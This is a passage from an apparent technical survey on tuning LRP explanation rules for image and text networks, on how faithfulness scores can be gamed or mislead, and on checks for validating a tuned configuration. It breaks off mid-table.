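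Achtibat and colleagues tuned their settings for vision transformers by grid search. They grouped layers by function instead of depth: the convolution that reads the image, the linear layers that feed the attention mechanism, the linear layer that follows it, and all other linear layers. For these groups they tried LRP-ε, their γ rule, the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, and a rule that uses only positive contributions. The most faithful composite used γ = 0.25 in the convolution, LRP-ε in the linear layers before and after attention, and γ = 0.05 in the other linear layers.

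They scored faithfulness by the area between the LRF and MoRF curves, as in SRG. Their curves record the raw class score, so values can exceed 1. They compared two ways of handling attention on 3,200 ImageNet images. AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image draws on the others, while the older CP-LRP treats these weights as constants.

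| Network | CP-LRP, LRP-ε only | CP-LRP with γ | AttnLRP with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

On ViT-B-16, switching from LRP-ε to the γ composite for ordinary layers added 3.53 to the score, while the new way of handling attention added 0.13. Without γ, CP-LRP would have scored below KernelSHAP, which reached 4.71.

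The search selected the same composite for AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so the tuned values carried over between two methods on the same kind of network. Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different values, and they list the need to adjust γ for vision transformers as a limitation. For language models, they found no visible noise and used LRP-ε in all linear layers, so the values tuned for images do not carry over to text.

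Some later work still fixes γ at the default of 0.25. *HiLRP* does this for vision transformers, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) does it for its LRP baseline on ReLU networks. A small γ is less likely to cause instability in a ReLU network, but an untuned baseline may understate how well LRP can perform.

Other ways of rewriting a network besides canonization can change a heatmap. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites a case in which rearranging a network's ReLU operations alone changed the heatmap.

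### Removing the division

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* proposes a rule, R-LRP, with no values to tune. It omits the neuron's sum from the denominator and divides by the number of inputs $M_k$ instead:

$$R_j \propto \sum_k \frac{a_j\, w_{jk}}{M_k}\, R_k$$

This removes the risk of dividing by a small sum, except at shortcut connections like those in ResNet-50, where the method rescales the two branches before adding them. The paper says the rule still conserves relevance up to a factor. However, this factor differs between neurons, because each neuron now passes back its relevance multiplied by its own sum.

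The difference affects the heatmap. Suppose two ReLU neurons without biases have activations of 1 and 3 and connect to the output with weights of 3 and 1. Each contributes 3 to the output, and under LRP-0 each passes back a relevance of 3. Under R-LRP, the second neuron passes back three times as much as the first if both have the same number of inputs. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 changes the R-LRP heatmap, even though the ReLU network still computes the same function. R-LRP replaces the choice of γ with a fixed weighting toward strongly active neurons.

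The evidence that R-LRP can replace tuning is limited. In one test, a small network classified handwritten digits using only the pixels each method ranked highest, with the rest blacked out. All the methods soon exceeded 95% accuracy as more pixels were shown. The LRP rules in the comparison used common preset values, such as γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, so the test does not show how R-LRP compares with a tuned configuration. The user also still has to choose whether to rank pixels by absolute or signed relevance. Absolute relevance gave lower accuracy than signed relevance when only a very small share of pixels was visible, but its accuracy was over 98% when 5% were visible.

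### When to use a rule instead of a search

Lifted γ is useful when neurons with negative sums carry relevance. It is also safer on new images than a fixed γ, because a value that worked on every image in the search can still cause a near-zero denominator on another one. It helps little in VGG-16, because active neurons without a bias have $N < P$, so a minimum γ of 1 or more is never lifted and the user still has to choose γ.

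The user still has to choose the minimum, and Binder and colleagues show results for 5, 10, 100 and 1000. High values bring lifted γ close to the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. With a minimum of 1000, the two rules gave nearly identical results in the stability test on ResNet-50. This alpha-beta rule can make heatmaps independent of the class, as it did on VGG-16, so a user who chooses a high minimum should run the random logit test first.

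If no score is trustworthy enough to optimize, a rule that prevents extreme values is a reasonable default. If there is a good score, the user can first choose a formula that avoids near-zero denominators and then search over its remaining settings. For a transformer, the user could score the AttnLRP composite alongside lifted γ at four or five minimum values, and start a larger search only if the scores differ clearly.

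## Why a higher score need not mean a more faithful map

A clear difference in score does not show that one configuration explains the network better unless the score measures what the network uses. Every commonly used score can rise for other reasons.

### The case for tuning

Every use of LRP requires a rule and its parameter values for each layer. Users who don't tune these usually adopt a preset that earlier researchers chose by looking at heatmaps of other networks. Such presets do not always work as well on a new network. Pahde and colleagues compared two presets that use LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones, one with α = 1 and the other with α = 2. Both had an AOPC of 0.39 on the canonized VGG-16, but on the canonized EfficientNet-B0, α = 1 scored 0.30 and α = 2 only 0.20. Someone who liked the α = 2 heatmaps on VGG-16 and kept the preset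 for EfficientNet-B0 would unknowingly have got a score a third lower than with α = 1.

Judging by eye also favors heatmaps that match the viewer's expectations. A score uses a standard set in advance, and other people can recompute it on new images to check whether a setting's advantage holds, which they cannot do with an impression that a heatmap looks right.

Optimizing a measure is not a problem in itself. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) note in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that reducing the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision. They want explanation scores to work the same way, so that serious efforts to raise a score produce better explanations.

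Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation is meant to show about a model, so two scores can disagree without either being in error. Suppose a network gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.8 with only the word "superb" and 0.7 with everything except "superb". For "moving", the two values are 0.5 and 0.3. "Superb" scores better on sufficiency, which measures how well a word supports the prediction on its own, while "moving" scores better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction drops when the word is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two scores, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in output, can each reverse the others' rankings. Choosing which score to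 optimize therefore also means choosing what the heatmap is meant to show.

### How a localization score can hide a shortcut

Localization scores measure faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Suppose many training photographs of horses carried a photographer's watermark, and on one such photograph the watermark supplies 70% of the evidence for "horse" and the animal 30%. Configuration A puts 35% of the relevance on the horse, and configuration B puts 80% there. A is off by 5 percentage points and B by 50, but a search that maximizes relevance mass accuracy selects B. The user then sees a heatmap concentrated on the horse and has no reason to suspect that the network will fail on photographs without the watermark.

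A single value of ε can cause this difference. Say the output is 1, and that it comes from one neuron that detects the watermark and one that detects the horse. The watermark neuron has an activation of 0.04 and an outgoing weight of 17.5, so it contributes 0.7. The horse neuron has an activation of 1.2 and a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.3. If neither neuron has a bias, LRP-ε passes back a fraction $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ of each neuron's relevance:

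| | Relevance on the watermark | Relevance on the horse | Share on the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contributions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 30% |
| A, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 35% |
| B, ε = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 80% |

The larger ε removes the watermark from the map because the watermark's neuron has a small activation, even though its large outgoing weight makes it decisive. Two other measurements would reveal the problem. Only 26% of the output reaches the pixels under B, compared with 86% under A. A also scores better on pixel flipping. If the watermark and the horse each fill one patch and their contributions add up, flipping patches in A's order removes the watermark first and gives an AOPC of 0.57, while B's order removes the horse first and gives 0.43.

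A heatmap can score well on localization without depending on the network. Pahde and colleagues warn that most ImageNet objects are near the center of the picture, so a method that always marked the center would do well. In their results for VGG-16 without canonization, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 in every layer had the highest relevance rank accuracy of three configurations (0.70 against 0.69 and 0.63), although its heatmaps were the same whichever class it explained. On Pascal VOC, where the objects are not centered, the same rule scored 0.40, below the 0.46 of the composite that uses LRP-ε near the output.

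The objection is much weaker when the task requires the network to use the object. Pahde and colleagues also tested a network on CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial pictures with questions about the shape, size, color or material of objects. Each question comes with a mask of the objects needed to answer it. A network cannot reliably name the color of a particular cube from the background, so relevance on the background is probably an error in the heatmap. Canonization raised relevance rank accuracy on complex questions from 0.54 to 0.63, and this increase is good evidence of a better explanation. Questions that the network answers wrongly are still best left out, and yes-or-no questions need care because the network can often get them right by guessing.

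For ordinary photographs, the user can check the assumption by covering the object and the background separately and comparing how much the output drops, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did. It is better to compare the drops class by class, because an average over the whole dataset may miss a watermark that occurs in only one class.

### When removing pixels confuses the network

Pixel flipping makes no assumption about which parts of an image the network uses, but it runs the network on images unlike any in its training data. Suppose that graying out a dog's ear lowers the output for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6 because it removes evidence of the dog, while graying out a patch of lawn lowers it from 0.9 to 0.5 because the gray square looks like a paving stone and suggests another class. A heatmap that ranks the lawn above the ear gets the better score, although the network did not rely on the lawn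 in the original photograph.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

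Their remedy is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The user computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the most relevant 10% of pixels in each image, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images and records its accuracy. The user then repeats this for 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Lower accuracy means a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and percentage to average out random variation. Doing the same for the 1,296 configurations in the VGG-13 grid would require 32,400 trained networks, so ROAR is suitable for comparing a few shortlisted configurations but not for the search.

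More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose feature 1 is a signal plus noise, feature 2 is the same noise alone, and feature 3 is the signal plus twice the noise. A network that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 recovers the signal, so it relies on feature 2. If the user removes feature 2, a retrained network can still recover the signal by doubling feature 1 and subtracting feature 3. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR rates feature 2 as unimportant.

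The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR have the same structure. All 16 features share a source of noise, and only 4 contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues treated a ranking that puts the other 12 first as the worst possible one. Removing those 12 quickly lowered accuracy without retraining, but under ROAR accuracy did not fall until the 4 informative features began to be removed. They counted this as a success for ROAR, but a least-squares model fitted to such data generally gives weight to the 12 features to cancel the noise. The test without retraining therefore partly reflected what that model uses, while ROAR reflected where the data contain the signal.

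Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model and that redundancy can make its results misleading. If two regions carry the same information, a network retrained without one of them may be just as accurate.

#### Filling the gaps less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good heatmap marks the object, and a retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the gray area that replaces it. Accuracy stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a network that saw only which pixels one method had removed, not the image itself, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with full images.

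They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape of the removed region and $x'$ the altered image:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape. The third would offset the second, but it is zero when the shape is plainly visible in the altered image, as it is with a constant gray fill.

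Their method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), therefore makes the filled region hard to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weight 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four diagonal neighbors, and adds a little noise. When adjacent pixels are missing, the program solves for all of them together. Because the results look more natural, retraining makes little difference to the rankings. With this filling, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 in MoRF order and 0.94 in LRF order, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a constant fill. Without retraining, agreement between the two orders rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

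ROAD without retraining took 33 seconds per explanation method on CIFAR-10, while ROAR took 65 minutes. At those rates, evaluating 1,296 configurations would take about 12 hours with ROAD and 59 days with ROAR. The tests covered eight gradient-based methods, none of them LRP, and some disagreement between the two orders remained.

#### The advantage of blurry maps

Neither method removes the effect of a heatmap's shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps and scored them again. The blurring uses nothing but the heatmap. If $Z$ stands for the network and the explanation method, $A$ for the heatmap of image $X$, and $\tilde A$ for the blurred version, then

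$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X)$$

so a blurred heatmap cannot contain more information about the network than the original. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. The comparisons covered three datasets, many of the differences were small, and the coarse heatmaps of GradCAM showed no clear trend.

Some of the gains from blurring may come from averaging out noise, which may make the heatmap a better estimate of relevance even though it adds no information. But this cannot explain what Song and colleagues found when they removed regions at random from images in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. A retrained network had an accuracy of 71% when they removed half of each image as scattered pixels, and 28% when they removed half as a single rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, but the rectangle gets a far better score,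 since lower accuracy counts as better, because neighboring pixels can no longer fill in for the missing ones.

The shape of a heatmap also affects scores in ordinary pixel flipping. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) compares deletion, which is another name for flipping in MoRF order, with insertion. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most relevant pixels first, which traces the LRF curve in reverse. Spread-out maps scored better on insertion, and sharp maps scored better on deletion.

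None of these studies tested LRP configurations, but applying the flat rule to more layers directly makes the heatmap blurrier. A search that optimizes ROAR, ROAD or insertion scores could therefore choose this rule for many layers simply because blurry maps score well. To check for this, the user can blur the heatmaps from every finalist configuration by the same amount and score them again. If the ranking changes, the original score differences were at least partly due to smoothness.

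### Sparse and stable maps that miss the evidence

Sparseness and robustness need no altered images that might confuse the network, but they also say little about what it uses. The conflict between sparseness and AOPC on DenseNet-121 was not an isolated case. Pahde and colleagues found it on other networks and datasets too when they used the same configuration, α = 1 in every layer, which is equivalent to a method called Excitation Backprop:

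| Network and dataset | Sparseness, original | Sparseness, canonized | AOPC, original | AOPC, canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121, Pascal VOC | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DenseNet-161, Pascal VOC | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

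In every row, selecting for sparseness would rule out canonization, even though the canonized heatmaps better predict which regions affect the output. On DenseNet-161, it would give an AOPC one sixth as high as with canonization. AOPC is open to the objections above, but the gaps are large, and relevance rank accuracy on DenseNet-121 also rose with canonization, from 0.58 to 0.72 on ImageNet. Sparseness and AOPC do not always conflict, since canonization slightly raised both on VGG-16.

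Sparseness also seems easier to obtain than faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues tuned LRP-ε, they improved on LRP-0 in sparseness but not in faithfulness.

Choosing whether to canonize by average sensitivity, the robustness score, would have led to the right choice on DenseNet-121, where canonization improved the score from 0.57 to 0.17 (lower is better), but to the wrong one on EfficientNet-B4. With LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and α = 1 in the convolutional ones, the original EfficientNet-B4 produced more stable heatmaps than the canonized version (0.14 against 0.23), but their AOPC was worse (0.13 against 0.24).

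There is a general reason to expect such cases. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes robustness scores for treating two images as similar if they look similar to people, although the network may process them quite differently. Suppose a little noise makes a network rely on a bird's wing instead of its beak, while its prediction stays the same. A faithful heatmap should then shift from the beak to the wing, but average sensitivity penalizes this shift. Since every configuration in a search explains the same network, the metric favors those whose heatmaps respond least to changes in how the network processes the image.

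### What happens when the score becomes the target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Hsia and colleagues tested this with two metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on language models that classify texts. They trained a detector to recognize texts with missing words and wrapped it around the classifier. On a complete text, the wrapped model returned the original prediction. When the detector found that the important words were missing, the wrapped model assigned zero confidence to the original prediction, which is the ideal result for comprehensiveness.

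On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's accuracy on complete texts did not change, and the explanations usually stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the best unmanipulated method, LIME, at 0.38.

An LRP search cannot use this trick because it leaves the network unchanged. The experiment is still relevant because the two models behave almost identically on every text they would receive in practice, yet their scores differ fivefold. Much of the score therefore depended on behavior the explanation was never meant to describe.

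The EVAL-X score can also be high for words chosen without looking at how the classifier used them. EVAL-X uses a second model, trained on randomly masked texts, as a separate evaluator to check whether the selected words support the label. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's prediction and selected the words in the text that were most typical of that class in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass the test.

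Other scores have failed in simpler ways. The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that outperforms leading methods on existing metrics. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) studies language models that explain their own answers. One test inserts words into a text and checks whether the explanation mentions those that changed the answer. The paper proves that an explanation that repeats the whole text gets a perfect score.

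#### Direct optimization with a fixed network

The closest parallel to tuning is optimizing the heatmap while leaving the network unchanged. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for the pixels that gave the highest insertion score on each image. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the optimized heatmaps scored 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the best standard method.

Zhang and McMillan tested whether these heatmaps described the original prediction. For each complete image, they switched off channels in the last convolutional block, each time choosing the most important one, until the probability of the predicted class had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The standard methods kept 36 to 42% of their scores, but the optimized heatmaps kept 79%. The pixels selected by the optimized heatmaps were producing the right class mostly through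 channels that the network had not needed for the original image. The same kind of optimization could also make VGG-16 predict a chosen class from an all-black image in 95% of cases.

A second score, deletion, would have given some warning, because the optimized heatmaps did worse on it than every standard method, apart from one tie. Subtracting one score from the other, as the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) does, would have hidden these weak deletion results. On VGG-16 the difference is 0.54 for the optimized heatmaps and at most 0.39 for a standard method, and the optimized heatmaps also have a larger difference than the standard methods in the other three combinations of network and dataset. SRG corrects for the choice of replacement, but it doesn't protect against a search that exploits the altered images. Looking at both curves separately is safer.

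As a remedy, Zhang and McMillan block any optimization step that would push a neuron's activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, VGG-16 predicted the requested class from a black image in only 0.1% of cases, and the insertion score was still 0.51. Zhang and McMillan caution that their internal test ranks methods but doesn't set a threshold for calling one faithful, and that more natural ways of filling in pixels might limit the problem.

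Some explanation methods are beginning to train directly on the scores used to evaluate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce heatmaps with good deletion and insertion scores, and presents this as an advantage over methods that rely on heuristic assumptions. Because the model is trained on these two scores, good results on them are weak evidence that its heatmaps are faithful.

#### How much room an LRP search has

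None of these experiments tuned LRP, and an LRP search has much less freedom. Zhang and McMillan optimized five masks separately for each image, with one value per pixel, or about 250,000 values for a 224×224 image. Zhang and colleagues tuned 16 values in EVO-LRP and used them for all images. An LRP heatmap must also be computed from the network's weights and its activations on the original image, so a search cannot produce just any pattern that strongly activates the network.

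The one LRP method that Zhang and McMillan tested, AttnLRP on a vision transformer, showed no clear sign of the problem. It had the best deletion score in the comparison, and the network's internal activations during insertion stayed about as close to the original ones as they did with other standard methods. AttnLRP did slightly worse than the directly optimized heatmaps on a transformer version of the switching-off test (0.467 against 0.453), but all the methods scored about the same on that test.

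An LRP search is therefore unlikely to produce anything as extreme as a class prediction from a black image. The more realistic danger is that it selects a configuration that leaves out part of the evidence or smooths it away. In the watermark example, changing ε in one layer was enough to cause this.

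## Checking a tuned configuration on evidence it was not tuned on

A search can select a configuration that hides part of the evidence, so the user needs to check the result against evidence that the search did not use. The checks below are ordered roughly from the easiest to run to the hardest to interpret. It is best to plan them before the search starts, because the first one requires setting images aside.

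### New images

The winner of a grid search tends to look better than it is, because each score is an average over a limited number of images and the search keeps the highest. Suppose all 1,296 configurations in a grid are equally good. If the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be on average about 3.3 standard errors above the true value. With 64 images and a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, the standard error is 0.2/√64 = 0.025, so the winner would score about 0.08 too high. For comparison, the three presets that Pahde and colleagues tried on the canonized VGG-16 differed by only 0.03 in AOPC.

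In practice this selection bias is smaller, because every configuration explains the same images. An image that gives one configuration an unusually high score tends to do the same for the others, and an error that all configurations share cannot change which one wins. If σ is the standard deviation between images, $n$ the number of images and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two configurations, then

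$$\text{bias} \approx 3.3\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.9, the bias in the example falls from 0.08 to about 0.026. The factor 3.3 grows slowly with the number of configurations tried, from 2.8 for 256 to 4.1 for 30,000. Using four times as many images halves the bias, so adding images reduces it more than trying fewer configurations does.

To get an unbiased comparison, the user scores the winning configuration and a standard preset on several hundred images that were not used in the search, then compares the scores image by image. A winner that led by 0.04 during tuning passes if it leads by 0.03 on the new images, with a standard error of 0.005, but fails if its lead shrinks to 0.004. If the user then picks another winner, the new images have become part of the tuning, and a third set is needed. The new images should also cover the intended use. Bermúdez Schettino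 tuned on 50 photographs of axolotls, and testing on more axolotls would not show whether the settings suit other classes.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the 64 tuning images from their final evaluation of EVO-LRP, but this probably matters little. The faithfulness score of the tuned alpha-beta rule has a standard deviation of 0.11 between images. Even if the errors of all 30,000 configurations were independent, choosing the best one would inflate its score by about 4.1 × 0.11/8 = 0.06, compared with a score of 1.46. Testing on new images would probably give a similar score, but it could not resolve the doubts about what the score measures.

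### Other scores and other replacements

Even if a configuration still scores best on new images, its lead may depend on how the user altered them. In an occlusion test similar to pixel flipping, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with patches from a blurred copy. Blurring removes texture but keeps color, so a configuration that concentrates relevance on edges could score well with blurred patches but lose its lead with gray patches, which also remove color.

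The user can therefore repeat the test on the new images with one or two other replacements. Suppose the winner beats the preset by 0.40 to 0.37 with blurring but loses by 0.31 to 0.35 with gray patches. Its advantage depends on the blurring, and the user has no good reason to prefer it. If it beats the preset with every replacement, the choice of replacement probably did not determine the search result.

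Scores that the search did not optimize need more interpretation. A configuration tuned for faithfulness may produce less sparse heatmaps than the preset, which is a trade-off the user can accept. A drop in a second faithfulness score is more serious, because both scores are meant to estimate the same property. A sharp drop in an unrelated score can also be a warning. For example, if the heatmaps for different classes become nearly identical, the user should reject the configuration however well it scores on pixel flipping.

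EVO-LRP's published results do not allow this comparison, because when Zhang and colleagues tuned for two of their three scores together, they did not report the third.

### Standard composites and random configurations

The user should also score at least one standard composite on the new images, because a lead over LRP-0 alone, like EVO-LRP's, may come mostly from the choice of rules.

Comparing the tuned configuration with random ones shows how much the search contributed. If the user draws 60 configurations at random from the range that the search covered, the chance that at least one is in the best 5% of that range is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The user picks the best of the 60 on the tuning images, then compares it with the tuned configuration on the new images. If they score about the same, the long search was unnecessary. If a typical random configuration also scores about as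 well, the score barely depends on the settings, and there is little reason to prefer the exact values that the search found.

Randomly chosen configurations are a much stricter baseline than flipping patches in random order, because any heatmap that contains some information about the network should beat a random order.

### Tasks with a known answer

All these comparisons still rely on scores that may be wrong in the same way. A task in which only one part of the input contains the answer avoids this problem. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built CLEVR-XAI for this purpose in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. The dataset has 10,000 images of three to ten objects on a plain gray surface, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that can involve several. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

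They tried several configurations of LRP, and several versions of nine other methods, and kept the best of each. This table gives the average relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and relevance rank accuracy (RRA) on questions the network answered correctly:

| Method | RMA, simple | RRA, simple | RMA, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best configuration | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LRP, α = 1 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
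| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The best configuration used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 in every hidden layer and a special rule for bounded pixel values at the input. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results. Using it in all fully connected layers gave consistently worse results, and using it in every layer gave very poor ones. Arras and colleagues tested only ε = 0.001 and did not include LRP-γ, so their comparison of rules provides little evidence about which numerical values to use.

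Merging batch normalization into neighboring layers (canonization) did not help in their tuning, which used simple questions. This fits the later results of Pahde and colleagues, where canonization left RRA at 0.70 on simple questions and raised it only on complex ones.

Arras and colleagues tuned and scored the methods on the same simple questions, which they acknowledge is not usual practice in machine learning. The selection bias is negligible because they compared few configurations on nearly 40,000 questions. They then kept the settings fixed for the complex questions. LRP still came first, although these questions used the same images as the simple ones.

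Even a faithful heatmap may not reach a perfect score. LRP's RMA rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999. When the probability is lower, the network may be using other objects, which a faithful heatmap would then show. The masks also leave out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape. It therefore makes more sense to compare configurations with each other than to expect any of them to reach 1.

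The absolute scores also depend on how the three color channels are pooled. Arras and colleagues chose the best of ten pooling methods for each score, and squaring the relevance worked best for RMA. If the object has a relevance of 3 and the background 1, the object gets 75% of the total without squaring and 90% with it. Squaring can also hide errors of sign, because it makes negative relevance positive.

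#### A test on brain signals

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) checked LRP on a transformer that reads electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. They trained the transformer to detect heartbeats, which disturb the signal most at the electrodes closest to the heart. They used an LRP preset with γ = 0.25 in the early convolutions. In all five training runs, the relevance was concentrated at the expected electrode, low on the back of the head.

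The same heatmaps had opposite signs in some runs, so the test confirms where the relevance falls but not whether it counts for or against a heartbeat. The test is also coarse, because many configurations could highlight a single dominant electrode. A tuned configuration should pass it, but passing would not show that it is better than the preset.

In a second task, the network had to tell which fist, left or right, a person was moving or imagining moving. The heatmaps of its more successful versions highlighted electrodes near regions associated with eye movement. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested this by training 20 networks without ten electrodes around these regions. The median accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 73.6% to 53.0%, close to chance. Like ROAR, this test retrains the network, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the original network used.

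They also had to adapt AOPC, because the network has a single output that is positive for one side and negative for the other. Removing evidence for a negative decision raises the output, so they reversed the order of removal and the sign of the score in those cases. On the adapted measure, LRP scored 0.804, Gradient×Input 0.340 and a random order 0.052. Tuning LRP settings against AOPC needs the same correction on any network with one signed output.

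#### Planting a shortcut

For ordinary photographs, the user can create a known answer by planting a shortcut. For example, the user can add a small colored square to most training images of one class, fine-tune a copy of the network on them, and then add the square to photographs of other classes. If this raises the output for the chosen class from 0.1 to 0.9, the square is responsible for most of that output, and the heatmap should put most of the relevance on it. A configuration fails this test if its heatmap leaves out the square, as a large ε did with the watermark.

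The fine-tuned copy has different weights from the network the user wants to explain, so a configuration that passes on the copy may not work on the original. A failure is more informative, especially if a standard composite finds the square and the tuned configuration does not.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out (LOO) can test a configuration on the original network without any known answer. The user removes one feature at a time, such as a word or an image patch, and records how much the output changes:

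$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The user checks a configuration by correlating its relevance values with these changes. In a purely linear network without biases, LRP-0 matches LOO exactly if removing a feature means setting it to zero. For a photograph divided into 196 patches, LOO takes 197 runs of the network. The changes don't depend on the heatmap, so the user can compute them once and reuse them for every configuration.

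*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* applies this check to BERT, a language model, on two sets of film reviews: short ones from SST and longer ones from IMDB. It compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. The table also gives the difference between the LRF and MoRF scores, where higher is better, and includes LOO's own ranking of the words:

| Ranking | Correlation with LOO, SST | LRF − MoRF, SST | Correlation with LOO, IMDB | LRF − MoRF, IMDB |
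|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees much better with LOO, but AttnLRP has the larger difference between the two curves. A search that maximizes this difference would choose AttnLRP, and a later check against LOO would show its weaker agreement.

This objection is not decisive, because on IMDB (the last row) ranking words by LOO itself gives less than half the difference that either version of LRP achieves. LOO removes one word at a time, so it misses evidence that several words share. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and the output falls from 0.9 to 0.88 when either word alone is removed but to 0.5 when both are. LOO gives each word 0.02, although together they account for 0.4. A heatmap that gives each word 0.2 would disagree with LOO and arguably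 be more useful.

Low agreement with LOO is therefore weak evidence against a configuration when the input is highly redundant. Using larger patches or removing pairs of features reduces this problem. A tuned configuration has more clearly failed if it agrees with LOO much less than the preset does at every patch size.

LOO can also help locate a problem. Treating the attention weights as constants in only some of BERT's 12 layers improved agreement with LOO most in the middle and late layers, while passing relevance through the weights could be better in early ones. This suggests tuning the choice separately for each layer, which gives $2^{12}$ = 4,096 configurations.

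LOO depends only on the function a network computes, so comparing relevances with it also reveals differences caused by how the code was written. For example, a program might multiply the inputs 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, with a rule that splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors. The inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. LOO gives each input 24 in both cases. A configuration tuned on one implementation of a transformer may therefore need checking again on another.

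### Randomizing the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones should change the heatmap. Julius Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018. As the 2022 study by Binder and colleagues describes it, the user randomizes the layers one after another, starting at the output, and measures how similar the new heatmaps are to the original. Adebayo and colleagues suggested discarding methods whose heatmaps stay similar.

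LRP can have trouble with this test. In 2020, Leon Sixt and colleagues reported that heatmaps from several methods, including LRP, become independent of the later layers. Arras and colleagues summarize the reason as convergence to a rank-1 matrix, which can only produce one pattern, scaled up or down.

#### How a high γ erases the difference between classes

A small made-up network shows how this can happen when γ is high. Each layer has three neurons, and each neuron's inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, with the pattern shifted by one position from neuron to neuron. Two classes enter the stack with different relevance patterns that have the same total. Each layer then multiplies the distance between the two patterns by a fixed factor:

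| γ | Relevance shares of the three inputs | Factor per layer | Distance left after ten layers |
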